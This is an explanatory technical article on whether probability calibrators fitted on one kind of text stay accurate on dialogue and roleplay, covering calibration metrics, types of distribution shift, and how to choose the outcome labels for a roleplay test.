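# Do probability calibrators fitted on one kind of text work on dialogue and roleplay?

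## What a calibrator does and what it means for one to transfer

A probability calibrator is a small function that corrects the probabilities a machine-learning model produces. Many systems that read or write text attach a number between 0 and 1 to their output, such as a language model's confidence in its own answer or a safety filter's estimate that a message is harmful. Other software then acts on the number, for instance by blocking the message or sending a doubtful answer to a person. That only makes sense if the number matches how often the model is right, and for many neural networks it does not. Engineers therefore collect cases whose true outcome they know, compare the numbers with the outcomes and fit a correction. The correction is called a post-hoc calibrator because it is fitted after training and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

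The cases used to fit a calibrator might be exam questions, news articles or product reviews. The system may later be used on quite different text, such as a long chat, or roleplay, in which at least one party speaks as a character. Whether a correction learned on exam questions still holds for such text depends on what calibration is a property of.

### Calibration belongs to a model and a set of cases

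Let Y be a binary outcome, equal to 1 if the message really is harmful (or the answer really is correct) and 0 if not, and let S be the model's score for the case. The score is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every value s that the score takes.

Of all the cases to which a calibrated model gives 0.8, 80% should turn out positive. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration the same way for a classifier's confidence in its own prediction, with the probability taken over the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Calibration therefore depends on the text as well as the model, and a claim that a model is calibrated needs to specify the text. Suppose a filter gives 0.8 to any message containing a threat of violence. If 80 of every 100 such messages in a company's incoming mail are real threats, the filter is calibrated for that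 mail. In a fantasy roleplay, the same filter gives 0.8 to the villain's threats, but perhaps 5 in 100 are real, so 0.8 is far too high.

Calibration also describes groups of answers. It measures how often answers with a given confidence are right, but not whether any particular answer is right (Brom and Weigang, 2026, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*). A perfectly calibrated score can still be uninformative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a mailbox in which 60% of messages are spam. A filter that outputs 0.6 for every message is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish spam from other messages.

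When a model chooses among more than two options, researchers usually treat the problem as binary. S becomes the probability of the top option, and Y is 1 if that option is right. This is weaker than requiring every option's probability to be correct.

### Four calibrators

Most calibrators work on logits, the unbounded numbers that a network turns into probabilities in its last step. With two options, a single logit z is enough. It is the log-odds of the probability p, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns it back into p. With more options, each has its own logit, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

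| Method | Calibrated probability | Fitted numbers | Loss minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z / T), or σ(z / T) with two options | 1: the temperature T > 0 | log loss |
| Platt scaling | σ(a·z + b) | 2: slope a and offset b | log loss |
| Histogram binning | θₘ, the share of positives among the fitting cases in the same bin m | M, one for each bin | squared error |
| Isotonic regression | f(p), a step function that never decreases | the height and edges of each step; the data decide how many steps | squared error |

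If a model gives a confidence of 0.90, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 9 = 2.197. A temperature of T = 2 halves the log-odds to 1.099, which σ converts to a confidence of 0.75. With T = 0.5, the log-odds double and the confidence rises to 0.988. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.50 whatever the temperature. Platt scaling can change it because it adds an offset b. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, 0.90 becomes about 0.52 and 0.50 becomes 0.27. Platt scaling can therefore correct the scores when positives are simply rarer than the scores suggest, but temperature scaling can't because it has no offset.

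Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling to the calibration of neural networks, comparing it with other methods on image and document classifiers. Before correction, most of their models had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4% to 10%. One 110-layer image classifier had an error of 16.5%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.3%. Temperature scaling had less of an advantage on text. It cut the error of a newsgroup post classifier from 8.0% to 4.1%, while histogram binning cut it to 3.6%. More flexible methods could also make calibration worse. Matrix scaling fits a full linear transformation of the logits, which takes about 40,000 numbers for a classifier of 200 bird species, and it raised the error there from 9.2% to 21.1%. On a set of Reuters articles, where the raw error was only 0.85%, temperature scaling, histogram binning and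 isotonic regression all raised it slightly, even though they had been fitted on the same kind of text.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) examines the mathematics of temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter model to test whether binary forecasts were calibrated. They show that the method also works when only a model's probabilities are available, because raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum gives the same answer as using the logits. The loss is convex in 1/T, and it has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one fitting case wrong. If the model gets them all right, the best temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence towards certainty. This is a risk when the fitting sample is small and easy, so they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1. They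 also prove that temperature scaling is the only calibrator linear in the logits that never changes which option has the highest probability.

Temperature scaling can fail when a model's probabilities are rounded. Brom and Weigang could not apply it to Jev, a commercial model that reports each probability only to the nearest hundredth. In roughly three out of four answers, the top option has a reported probability of 1.00, which a temperature cannot change because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

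### Measuring the error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual summary. One sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

An invented set of 1,000 answers shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
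|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.0325 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.048 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.803 | 0.694 | | ECE = 0.109 |

The model is overconfident in every bin, so here the ECE equals the difference between overall mean confidence and overall accuracy. In general the ECE is at least as large as that difference, because overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. The two can cancel within a bin, which is one reason the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Small samples also inflate it.

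ECE has a deeper weakness. The filter that outputs 0.6 for every message has an ECE of zero, so a calibrator could earn a perfect mark by flattening all scores to the base rate. Proper scores do not reward this. The Brier score is the mean of (s − y)², and the log loss is the mean of −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. Both reach their lowest expected value only when the forecaster reports the true probability. Roitman works through an email whose true chance of being spam is 0.7:

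| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.764 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Overstating by 0.2 and hedging by 0.2 add the same amount to the Brier score, but overstating adds more to log loss. The two scores diverge for extreme forecasts. A forecast of 0.99 for something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6, and log loss has no upper limit. Some authors, including Brom and Weigang, sum the squared error over all options, which gives twice the binary formula's figure when there are two options. Brier scores from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

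Both proper scores combine calibration with the model's ability to separate positives from negatives. AUROC measures the separation alone. Draw one positive and one negative case at random, with scores S⁺ and S⁻:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · P(S⁺ = S⁻)

A value of 0.5 means the score ranks cases no better than chance, and 1 means every positive case scores above every negative one.

### Why good ranking is no evidence of calibration

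AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, and equal scores stay equal, so applying g to every score leaves AUROC unchanged on any set of cases. The same AUROC is therefore compatible with excellent or terrible calibration. If every positive case scores 0.52 and every negative case scores 0.51, AUROC is a perfect 1, but the scores are badly calibrated, because all of the cases scored 0.52 are positive and none of those scored 0.51 are. A team that moves its classifier to roleplay and finds AUROC as high as before knows that the classifier still ranks cases well, but not whether 90% of the cases scored 0.9 are positive.

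*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares two confidence scores for a language model that forecasts events. The first is the probability that the model writes at the end of its forecast, and the second comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The AUROCs are nearly the same, 0.756 for the written probability and 0.758 for the probe, but the probe is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts with a written probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

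Some calibrators are not strictly increasing, so they can change AUROC. Isotonic regression maps all scores on one step to the same value, and these new ties can move AUROC a little. Histogram binning can assign a lower probability to a bin of higher scores. Platt scaling reverses the whole order if the fitted slope is negative. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports a slope of −0.30 in one of its fifteen fits, for a model that answered 94% of the questions correctly and so left few errors to fit the calibrator on.

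Roitman writes that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs, which is true with two options but can fail with three. For example, one case might have option probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. The first has the higher top probability, but at T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51, so the second ranks higher. Temperature scaling does always preserve the order of the options within a case.

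### The probabilities that people calibrate

"The model's confidence" can refer to several different numbers, even for one and the same answer.

The most direct measure of confidence is the next-token probability. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Getting a confidence for a whole answer requires choosing which tokens to count and how to combine them. Ma and colleagues tried several ways on answers to school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Averaging over the tokens of the final answer gave an ECE of 0.166, and averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave 0.053.

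People who use a model mostly care about what it answers, not how it words the answer. One can estimate the probability of an answer's meaning by sampling many replies and counting how many share that meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have only had next-token training, are remarkably well calibrated in this sense, though later training can make their calibration worse. By Roitman's calculation, estimating such a probability to within 0.05 can take 385 samples.

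A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, as the forecaster above did. Another method, called P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Researchers still disagree about which of these methods is best calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best one can change with the measurement used, even when the answers are identical. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence did best for one of three models, and a probe was generally the most effective for the other two.

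The remaining scores come from systems that read text someone else wrote: a classifier, a judge (a language model that grades another's output), a probe, or a typed-decision model. The last kind is recent. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes a model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. The caller can change the options with every call, whereas an ordinary classifier's labels are fixed in training. Jev and the open-weight Laya are both typed-decision models. Each returns a field called "confidence", but users have to check what it measures. Jev's is (k·p − 1) / (k − 1), where p is the top probability and k the number of options, so with five options a top probability of 0.80 appears as 0.75. Laya's is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Comparing either figure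 directly with accuracy would suggest a calibration error where there may be none.

A calibrator fitted on one of these scores corrects only that score. Switching from answer tokens to P(True), or from one model to another, calls for a new fit even when the text stays the same.

### Transfer and refitting

Most work on calibrators assumes that the cases used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution, an assumption Guo and colleagues state explicitly. Transfer does not make this assumption. It means fitting a calibrator g on labelled cases from a source domain, such as exam questions, and applying it unchanged to a target domain, such as roleplay. The alternative is refitting, which means labelling some target cases and fitting a new calibrator on them.

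For each raw score s, let r(s) be the share of cases with that score that turn out positive. An ideal calibrator for the source replaces s with the source's r(s). It gives correct probabilities on the target if the target has the same r(s) at every score that occurs there. If the calibrator is strictly increasing, this condition is also necessary. Similarity in vocabulary, length or style is neither necessary nor sufficient for r(s) to match.

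Ma and colleagues give a small example of calibrator transfer, using the answer-token confidence of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. The model solves 82% of GSM8K and 35% of the harder GSMHard. On GSMHard, the raw scores have an ECE of 0.62. An isotonic calibrator fitted on GSM8K lowers this to about 0.41, while one fitted on GSMHard itself lowers it to 0.06. In the other direction, the calibrator fitted on GSMHard raises the ECE on GSM8K from 0.17 for the raw scores to about 0.36.

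A transferred calibrator can improve on the raw score and still be much worse than a calibrator refitted on the target text. Refitting needs labels from the target, though, and Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Thermometer* that people often use language models on new tasks without labelled data. In open-ended dialogue, even defining the labels can be difficult. Ma and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers are plainly right or wrong, while in conversation it can be unclear what a correct reply would be. Without a settled Y, there is nothing to calibrate against.

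## Why a change of domain breaks a calibrator

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, a calibrator can be wrong on roleplay because it was fitted only to source cases. For a roleplay case with score s, even an ideal calibrator returns r_source(s) = E[Y | S = s], the share of positives among source cases with that score. If the share among target cases with that score, r_target(s), is different, the calibrated probability is off by |r_target(s) − r_source(s)|. If the calibrator is strictly increasing, its calibration error on the target is the average of this gap over the target's scores.

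The rate at a score is an average over all the texts that receive it:

r(s) = Σₓ P(X = x | S = s) · P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The correct probability for a given score depends on which texts receive that score and how likely each one is to be positive. A new domain can change either or both.

### A changed mix of texts

Suppose a model often assigns a confidence of 0.8 to its replies to both factual questions and banter. At that score, its replies are right 90% of the time for factual questions and 50% of the time for banter.

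| Domain | Share of questions | Share of banter | Right at score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% |
| Target | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 60% |

A calibrator fitted on the source text doesn't change a probability of 0.8, because it is correct there. The same probability is 0.2 too high on the target text, even though the model is as good at questions and at banter as before.

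This is covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the probability of each outcome given the full input stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that calibration can be relied on to survive this shift only if the classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning its score equals the true probability for every input. Every text with a score of 0.8 would then have an 80% chance of being positive, whatever the mix of texts. Real classifiers give the same score to texts with different chances of being positive. A calibrator that uses only the score can't separate these texts, so it maps the score to their average chance in the data it was fitted on, and that average can change when the mix does.

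Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found such lumping in many combinations of model and benchmark, though some models were wrong by about the same amount everywhere. One of their synthetic datasets has three clusters of inputs, in which the true log-odds differ from the model's by −1, 0 and +1. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a true rate of about 60%, 80% or 92%, depending on the cluster. The errors nearly cancel over the whole dataset, so the model looks well calibrated, but it would be clearly overconfident on a new domain made up mostly of the first cluster.

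Covariate shift does not always change the curve. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the curve stays the same if and only if the average of P(Y = 1 | X) among the inputs at each score stays the same. This follows directly from the formula above, since that average is r(s). The two domains need not contain similar inputs. In the paper's example, the input is a single number x, which follows a bell curve centred on −0.5 in the source and on +0.5 in the target. The score is 1 − x²/4 and the true probability is 1 − |x|/2. Inputs of x = −1 and x = 1 both score 0.75, and both have a true probability of 0.5. About 73% of the cases with this score lie at −1 in the source and at 1 in the target, but the rate is 0.5 in both domains. The raw score is badly calibrated in both, and the same calibrator corrects it in both.

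That example relies on symmetry, which is rare in real data. When Dong and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on ImageNet photographs, its ECE was 1.5% on photographs and 55.8% on sketches of the same kinds of object.

### A changed rate of positives

Developers often fit a safety filter on a balanced sample, with as many harmful messages as harmless ones, and then run it on traffic where harm is much rarer. Under label shift, the share of positives changes but the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. The correction follows from Bayes' rule in odds form:

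odds of Y = 1 given the score = (likelihood ratio of the score) × (odds of Y = 1 before seeing it)

The likelihood ratio is P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0). Label shift leaves it unchanged because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If half the source cases are positive, the prior odds are 1, and a calibrated 0.8 has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If 10% of target cases are positive, the prior odds are 1/9 and the new odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9. The same score then corresponds to a probability of (4/9) / (1 + 4/9) = 4/13, or about 0.31.

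| Calibrated probability at 50% positives | Odds | Odds at 10% positives | Correct probability at 10% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.11 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11 | 0.92 |

On the log-odds scale, every score moves down by the same amount, ln 9 = 2.197. Platt scaling can make this correction exactly, with a slope of 1 and an offset of −2.197, but temperature scaling can't. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out that even the Bayes-optimal rule for the source needs a correction once the positive rate changes.

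The correction also carries over any error already in the score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the error stays the same size in log-odds but can grow or shrink in probability. For example, if the source score is 0.6 when it should be 0.5, the corrected score might be 0.143 when it should be 0.10, so the error shrinks from 0.10 to 0.043.

Roleplay is unlikely to fit the assumption behind this derivation. Harm may well be rarer there, but the harmless messages also look different, because a villain's harmless threats read like real ones. Harmless messages then get high scores more often, so even 0.31 may be too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026) found in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a label-shift correction did no better on average than raw scores when they moved calibrators between ordinary language tasks.

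### The same words with a different label

Suppose the message "I know where you live" is a real threat in 80% of the cases that people send to a harassment desk and in 2% of the cases where it occurs in a detective roleplay. A filter that reads one message at a time gives it the same score in both places. A calibrator that correctly converts this score to 0.80 for the harassment desk also returns 0.80 for the roleplay, which is 0.78 too high.

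This is conditional shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift. Whether a change counts as conditional depends on how much text the filter receives. If it also received the opening of the chat, where the users set up their detective story, the two inputs would no longer be identical. The probability of harm given the full input could then be the same in both domains, with only the mix of inputs differing. More context does not by itself fix the calibrator, because the calibrator uses only the filter's score. If the filter still gives both chats 0.8, the calibrator will assign them the same probability.

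The label can also change because people apply a different rule. Suppose 1,000 messages score 0.8, and moderators of a general chat service mark 800 of them as violations. Moderators of an adult fiction site might mark 300 of the same messages under their own policy. The correct probability for these messages would then be 0.3 instead of 0.8.

A calibrator also depends on how annotators' votes were turned into labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes datasets with one label per input from datasets that keep the distribution of human answers, and notes that earlier studies of shift changed the inputs but not the label distribution. If six of ten annotators call a message harmful, a majority vote records a 1. A calibrator fitted on majority votes learns to give messages like this one a probability near 1, although a randomly chosen annotator would call it harmful only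 60% of the time. Annotators could easily disagree like this about roleplay, where they have to judge what a character's line means for the person typing it.

### A bias that the target does not share

A calibrator corrects the model's bias on the kind of text it was fitted on. Suppose the model is overconfident on exam questions and needs a temperature of T = 2, but its raw scores on dialogue are already right (T = 1). Dialogue predictions scored 0.90 are then correct 90% of the time, but the calibrator fitted on exam questions lowers their score to 0.75, introducing an error of 0.15. If the model were underconfident on dialogue and needed T = 0.5, the right value would be 0.988 and the error would grow to 0.24.

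Any of the changes above can cause this, so it is not a separate kind of shift. It explains why a transfer may help in one direction and hurt in the other. Ma and colleagues tested transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, one easier than the other. The calibrator fitted on the easier set lowers confidence too little for the harder set, but it still helped for both models and both calibration methods. The calibrator fitted on the harder set lowers confidence far too much for the easier set, and it generally made calibration worse.

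Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration under shift on images, text and ad-click data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large study of the problem. They distorted the images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images gave a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted ones, but the ECE rose markedly as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling still beat the raw scores on the distorted images. On the ad-click data, where they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones, it gave a worse Brier score than no calibration at all. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under shift on most tasks, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

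The text experiment in that study was less direct. Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on ten newsgroup topics and then gave it posts from ten others. None of the classifier's labels was right for these posts, so the researchers could not measure calibration and looked at how uncertain the predictions became. Temperature scaling did not make the predictions much more uncertain.

Most models of that period were overconfident, and shift made them more so. Newer image models are often underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A calibrator fitted to an underconfident model on those photographs raises its confidence. Distorting the images lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so the model's raw scores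 move closer to its actual accuracy, and the calibrator's increase then makes the model overconfident. For one recent model, EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. Calibration hurt EVA even on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected with the original ImageNet procedure.

The pattern doesn't hold for all recent models. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned some of the same architectures on skin images, calibration error again rose with classification error as the images became more distorted. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on huge amounts of similar data, not to the architecture.

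In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under natural changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new region, instead of artificial distortions. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembling also helped. Methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simple calibrators. For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set helped most. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the source data, so a team that judges its calibrator only on source text may choose the less robust one.

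### What a gap in accuracy can prove

A team that labels some target cases will usually notice a drop in accuracy before it notices anything about calibration. Afrin and Shihab work out what can follow from such a drop. Let g be the transferred calibrator, π the accuracy on the target (or the share of positives, for a classifier) and μ the mean of the calibrated scores g(S) there. They define the target calibration error as

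CE = E | E[Y | g(S)] − g(S) |,

which is the ECE with unlimited data and infinitely narrow bins. Afrin and Shihab prove that

CE ≥ |π − μ|.

The proof uses the positive rate minus the score at each calibrated score. Averaged over the target, this difference is π − μ, the overall positive rate minus the mean calibrated score. Calibration error averages the absolute differences, which can't cancel each other, so it is at least |π − μ|. If a model is right in 55% of dialogue cases and its mean calibrated confidence is 0.80, the calibration error is at least 0.25, whatever the shape of the curve.

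The bound also shows when a drop in accuracy is evidence of failure. If the mean calibrated score equals accuracy on the source, then

CE ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in mean calibrated score|.

Suppose accuracy falls by 0.30 from exam questions to dialogue. If mean confidence falls by only 0.10, the calibration error is at least 0.20. If mean confidence also falls by 0.30, the lower bound on that error is zero, which is not evidence that the calibrator failed. The scores may have correctly followed the drop in the model's accuracy.

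Unchanged accuracy also doesn't show that the transfer worked. Afrin and Shihab construct two targets with the same accuracy and distribution of scores. In both, half the cases score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and the calibrator doesn't change either score.

| Domain | Positive rate at score 0.25 | Positive rate at score 0.75 | Overall rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
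| Target A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Target B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The accuracy gap is zero for both targets, but the calibrator transfers perfectly to A and very badly to B. AUROC would distinguish them, at 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, but computing it requires labels for individual target cases, and anyone with those labels can check the calibration curve directly.

### What unlabelled target text can do

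Adjusting a calibrator using only unlabelled dialogue would save the expense of labelling, but no method can guarantee that this works without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical worlds in which every target case is the same text with the same score. In one world 25% of the cases are positive, and in the other 75% are. The source labels and the unlabelled target data are identical in both worlds, so any procedure must return the same probability q in both. Its error is |q − 0.25| in the first world and |q − 0.75| in the second. Because 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.5 apart, at least one of these errors must be 0.25 or more, and q = 0.5 makes both exactly 0.25.

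The two worlds differ by a conditional shift, which leaves no trace in the text. Methods that use unlabelled text therefore have to rule it out by assumption. Under covariate shift, the assumption is that P(Y | X) is the same in both domains, and it makes a full correction possible in principle. Give each source case the weight w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x). For any loss ℓ, such as the Brier score or log loss,

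E_target[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = E_source[w(X) · ℓ(g(S), Y)].

To prove the equation, we can write the left side as a sum over texts and labels, where each term contains P_target(x) · P(y | x). Replacing P_target(x) with w(x) · P_source(x) gives the right side. Fitting a calibrator on the weighted source cases is therefore equivalent to fitting it on labelled target cases.

In the example of questions and banter, questions fall from 75% to 25%, so they get a weight of 1/3, and banter rises from 25% to 75%, so it gets a weight of 3. The weighted share of correct answers at score 0.8 is then 0.75 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.60, which matches the true rate in the target domain.

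The identity holds only if the source covers the target. If the source contains no banter, there are no cases to weight up, which is a serious obstacle when moving from exam questions to roleplay. The identity also requires the true weights, which in practice have to be estimated from the text. Afrin and Shihab found so little overlap between ordinary language tasks that their weighted calibrator did no better than the unweighted one. Weighting can therefore fail for several reasons besides conditional shift, and a failed attempt does not show which one caused the failure.

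### Why flexible calibrators can overfit the source

Sampling noise is another source of error. If a histogram bin contains ten source cases and its true positive rate is 0.8, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.13, so that rate could easily be 0.7 or 0.9. Histogram binning and isotonic regression estimate many such local rates, each from part of the data, whereas temperature scaling uses every case to estimate one number. According to Dong and colleagues, the number of cases needed for binned estimates is proportional to B/ε², where B is the number of bins and ε is the tolerated error. Doubling the number of bins therefore doubles the cases needed, and halving the tolerated error quadruples them.

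A calibrator is less reliable in a new domain when many of the new scores fall in a range where the source data had few. If nearly all exam answers score above 0.7, the lower steps of an isotonic calibrator are fitted to only a few answers. Errors in those steps barely affect test results on exam answers, because low scores are rare there. If roleplay often produces scores around 0.4, the same poorly estimated steps determine many of its calibrated probabilities.

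More source data removes the noise, but even with unlimited cases, a flexible calibrator reproduces every bend in the source curve, including those that come from the source's mix of texts. Hekler and colleagues saw the consequence on images, where isotonic regression and a calibrator built from splines (smoothly joined curves) beat temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but by less as distortion grew. For one older model, temperature scaling worked better at the highest level of distortion.

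A calibrator with few parameters is not necessarily robust to a change of domain. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on 24 cases, the slope was close to zero in about a fifth of the fits. Those fits map every score to roughly the source's positive rate, so any change in that rate becomes calibration error. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, did slightly better than Platt scaling on average in their transfers.

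### When a transfer should succeed

A calibrator works on new text if that text has the same calibration curve as the text it was fitted on. It still helps if the two curves depart from the raw scores in the same direction and by similar amounts, which is a much easier condition to meet. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tested three datasets and found that Platt scaling fitted on any one of them improved results on the other two. The gains were largest and most consistent for confidence scores based on how closely repeated answers agree in meaning. Calibrators from another dataset occasionally beat those fitted on the target itself, which happened where the target's bias was weak and gave a calibrator little to learn from.

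When only the surface form of the text changes, a calibrator fitted on the original text can still help, but less than one fitted on the changed text. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a test of Laya, the open-weight typed-decision model, on four datasets rewritten in capital letters. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and the average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A histogram calibrator fitted on the normal text lowered the ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised text lowered it to 0.116, so the transferred calibrator achieved 63% of the possible improvement. Maya-v1, a fine-tuned model, had an ECE of only 0.056 on normal text. On capitalised text its ECE was 0.202 without calibration, 0.160 with the transferred calibrator and 0.091 with the one fitted on capitalised text, so the transfer achieved 38%. When a model is already nearly calibrated on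 the source text, the calibrator learns only a small correction and has little to transfer.

A stronger basis for transfer is calibration within groups of texts as well as overall. If a system returned 0.9 for the questions in the earlier example and 0.5 for the banter, it would be calibrated on any mix of the two. Researchers call the general version multicalibration. A predictor f is multicalibrated for a family of functions h if

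E[(Y − f(X)) · h(X) | f(X)] = 0 for every h in the family.

When h is 1 for banter and 0 for everything else, this condition requires calibration on banter. When h is the weight w from the previous argument, it requires calibration on the reweighted source, which under covariate shift is the target. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, credit this result to Kim and colleagues. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) relaxes it so that the family only needs to contain a good approximation to w. A calibrator that receives only the score can't meet the condition for questions and banter that share a score of 0.8, so it also needs some information about the text.

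Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, consider the case where the target domain is not known in advance. They link calibration on several known domains to performance on new ones. They call a classifier invariant if a given score goes with the same positive rate in every training domain. A classifier that is calibrated on each of those domains is invariant, and any invariant classifier can be calibrated on all of them with a single calibrator. In their example, patients with a score of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another. The average is 90%, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but the difference between hospitals suggests that it relies on features whose meaning varies between them.

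A classifier that is calibrated on each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them, because if a score of 0.8 means 80% in each domain, it means 80% in the mixture. Wald and colleagues extend this beyond mixtures only in a much simpler setting, with normally distributed features and a linear classifier. Some of the features are spurious, meaning that their relation to the label changes from domain to domain. If there are d spurious features and the classifier is calibrated on more than 2d sufficiently varied domains, it must give those features zero weight, and it is then calibrated on every further domain of the same type. Ten spurious features would require at least 21 domains, many more than most calibration tests include.

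Their experiments support the idea, though they mostly measure accuracy on new data rather than calibration. One experiment tested a classifier of toxic online comments, treating demographic groups as domains. Isotonic regression on the pooled groups raised the group accuracy of a conventionally trained model from 63.7% to 77.0%. A version that minimises the error of the worst group reached 79.0%, and fine-tuning with a penalty for miscalibration in each group reached 80.4%. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, the pooled and worst-group versions both raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.2%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 75.8%.

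Wald and colleagues regard their theory as motivation, not a full justification, since it covers only linear models with unlimited data. It also assumes that the domain has no direct effect on the label. A moderation policy with special rules for fiction breaks that assumption whenever the model's input doesn't show that the text is fiction. We could then infer little about roleplay from agreement among exam questions, news and reviews, because the special rules don't apply to any of them.

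## How to design the test for dialogue and roleplay

To test whether a calibrator works on roleplay, a team needs labelled roleplay and must first decide what the labels record. A line could count as "right" by several criteria, and it may meet some but not others.

### The outcome

In an invented roleplay set in 1750, one player speaks as a ship's surgeon and tells a feverish cabin boy, "Hold still, lad. Bleeding will bring the fever down by morning."

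| Outcome | Y | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most probable next word matches the recorded text | 0 | The model expected "nightfall", and the player wrote "morning" |
| The claim is true in the world | 0 | Bloodletting does not cure fevers |
| The claim is true in the story | 1 | The narrator later writes that the bleeding broke the fever overnight |
| The line fits the character | 1 | Surgeons of the time bled feverish patients |
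| A classifier's emotion label matches a reader's | 1 | Both chose "caring" |
| The line breaks the service's rules on harmful content | 0 | The moderator reads it as fiction |

A score of 0.9 would be a good forecast for three of these outcomes and a bad one for the other three, so good calibration on one outcome is not evidence of good calibration on another. The right outcome to test depends on how the software uses the score. It is the last one for a moderation filter and the second for a tool that checks medical claims.

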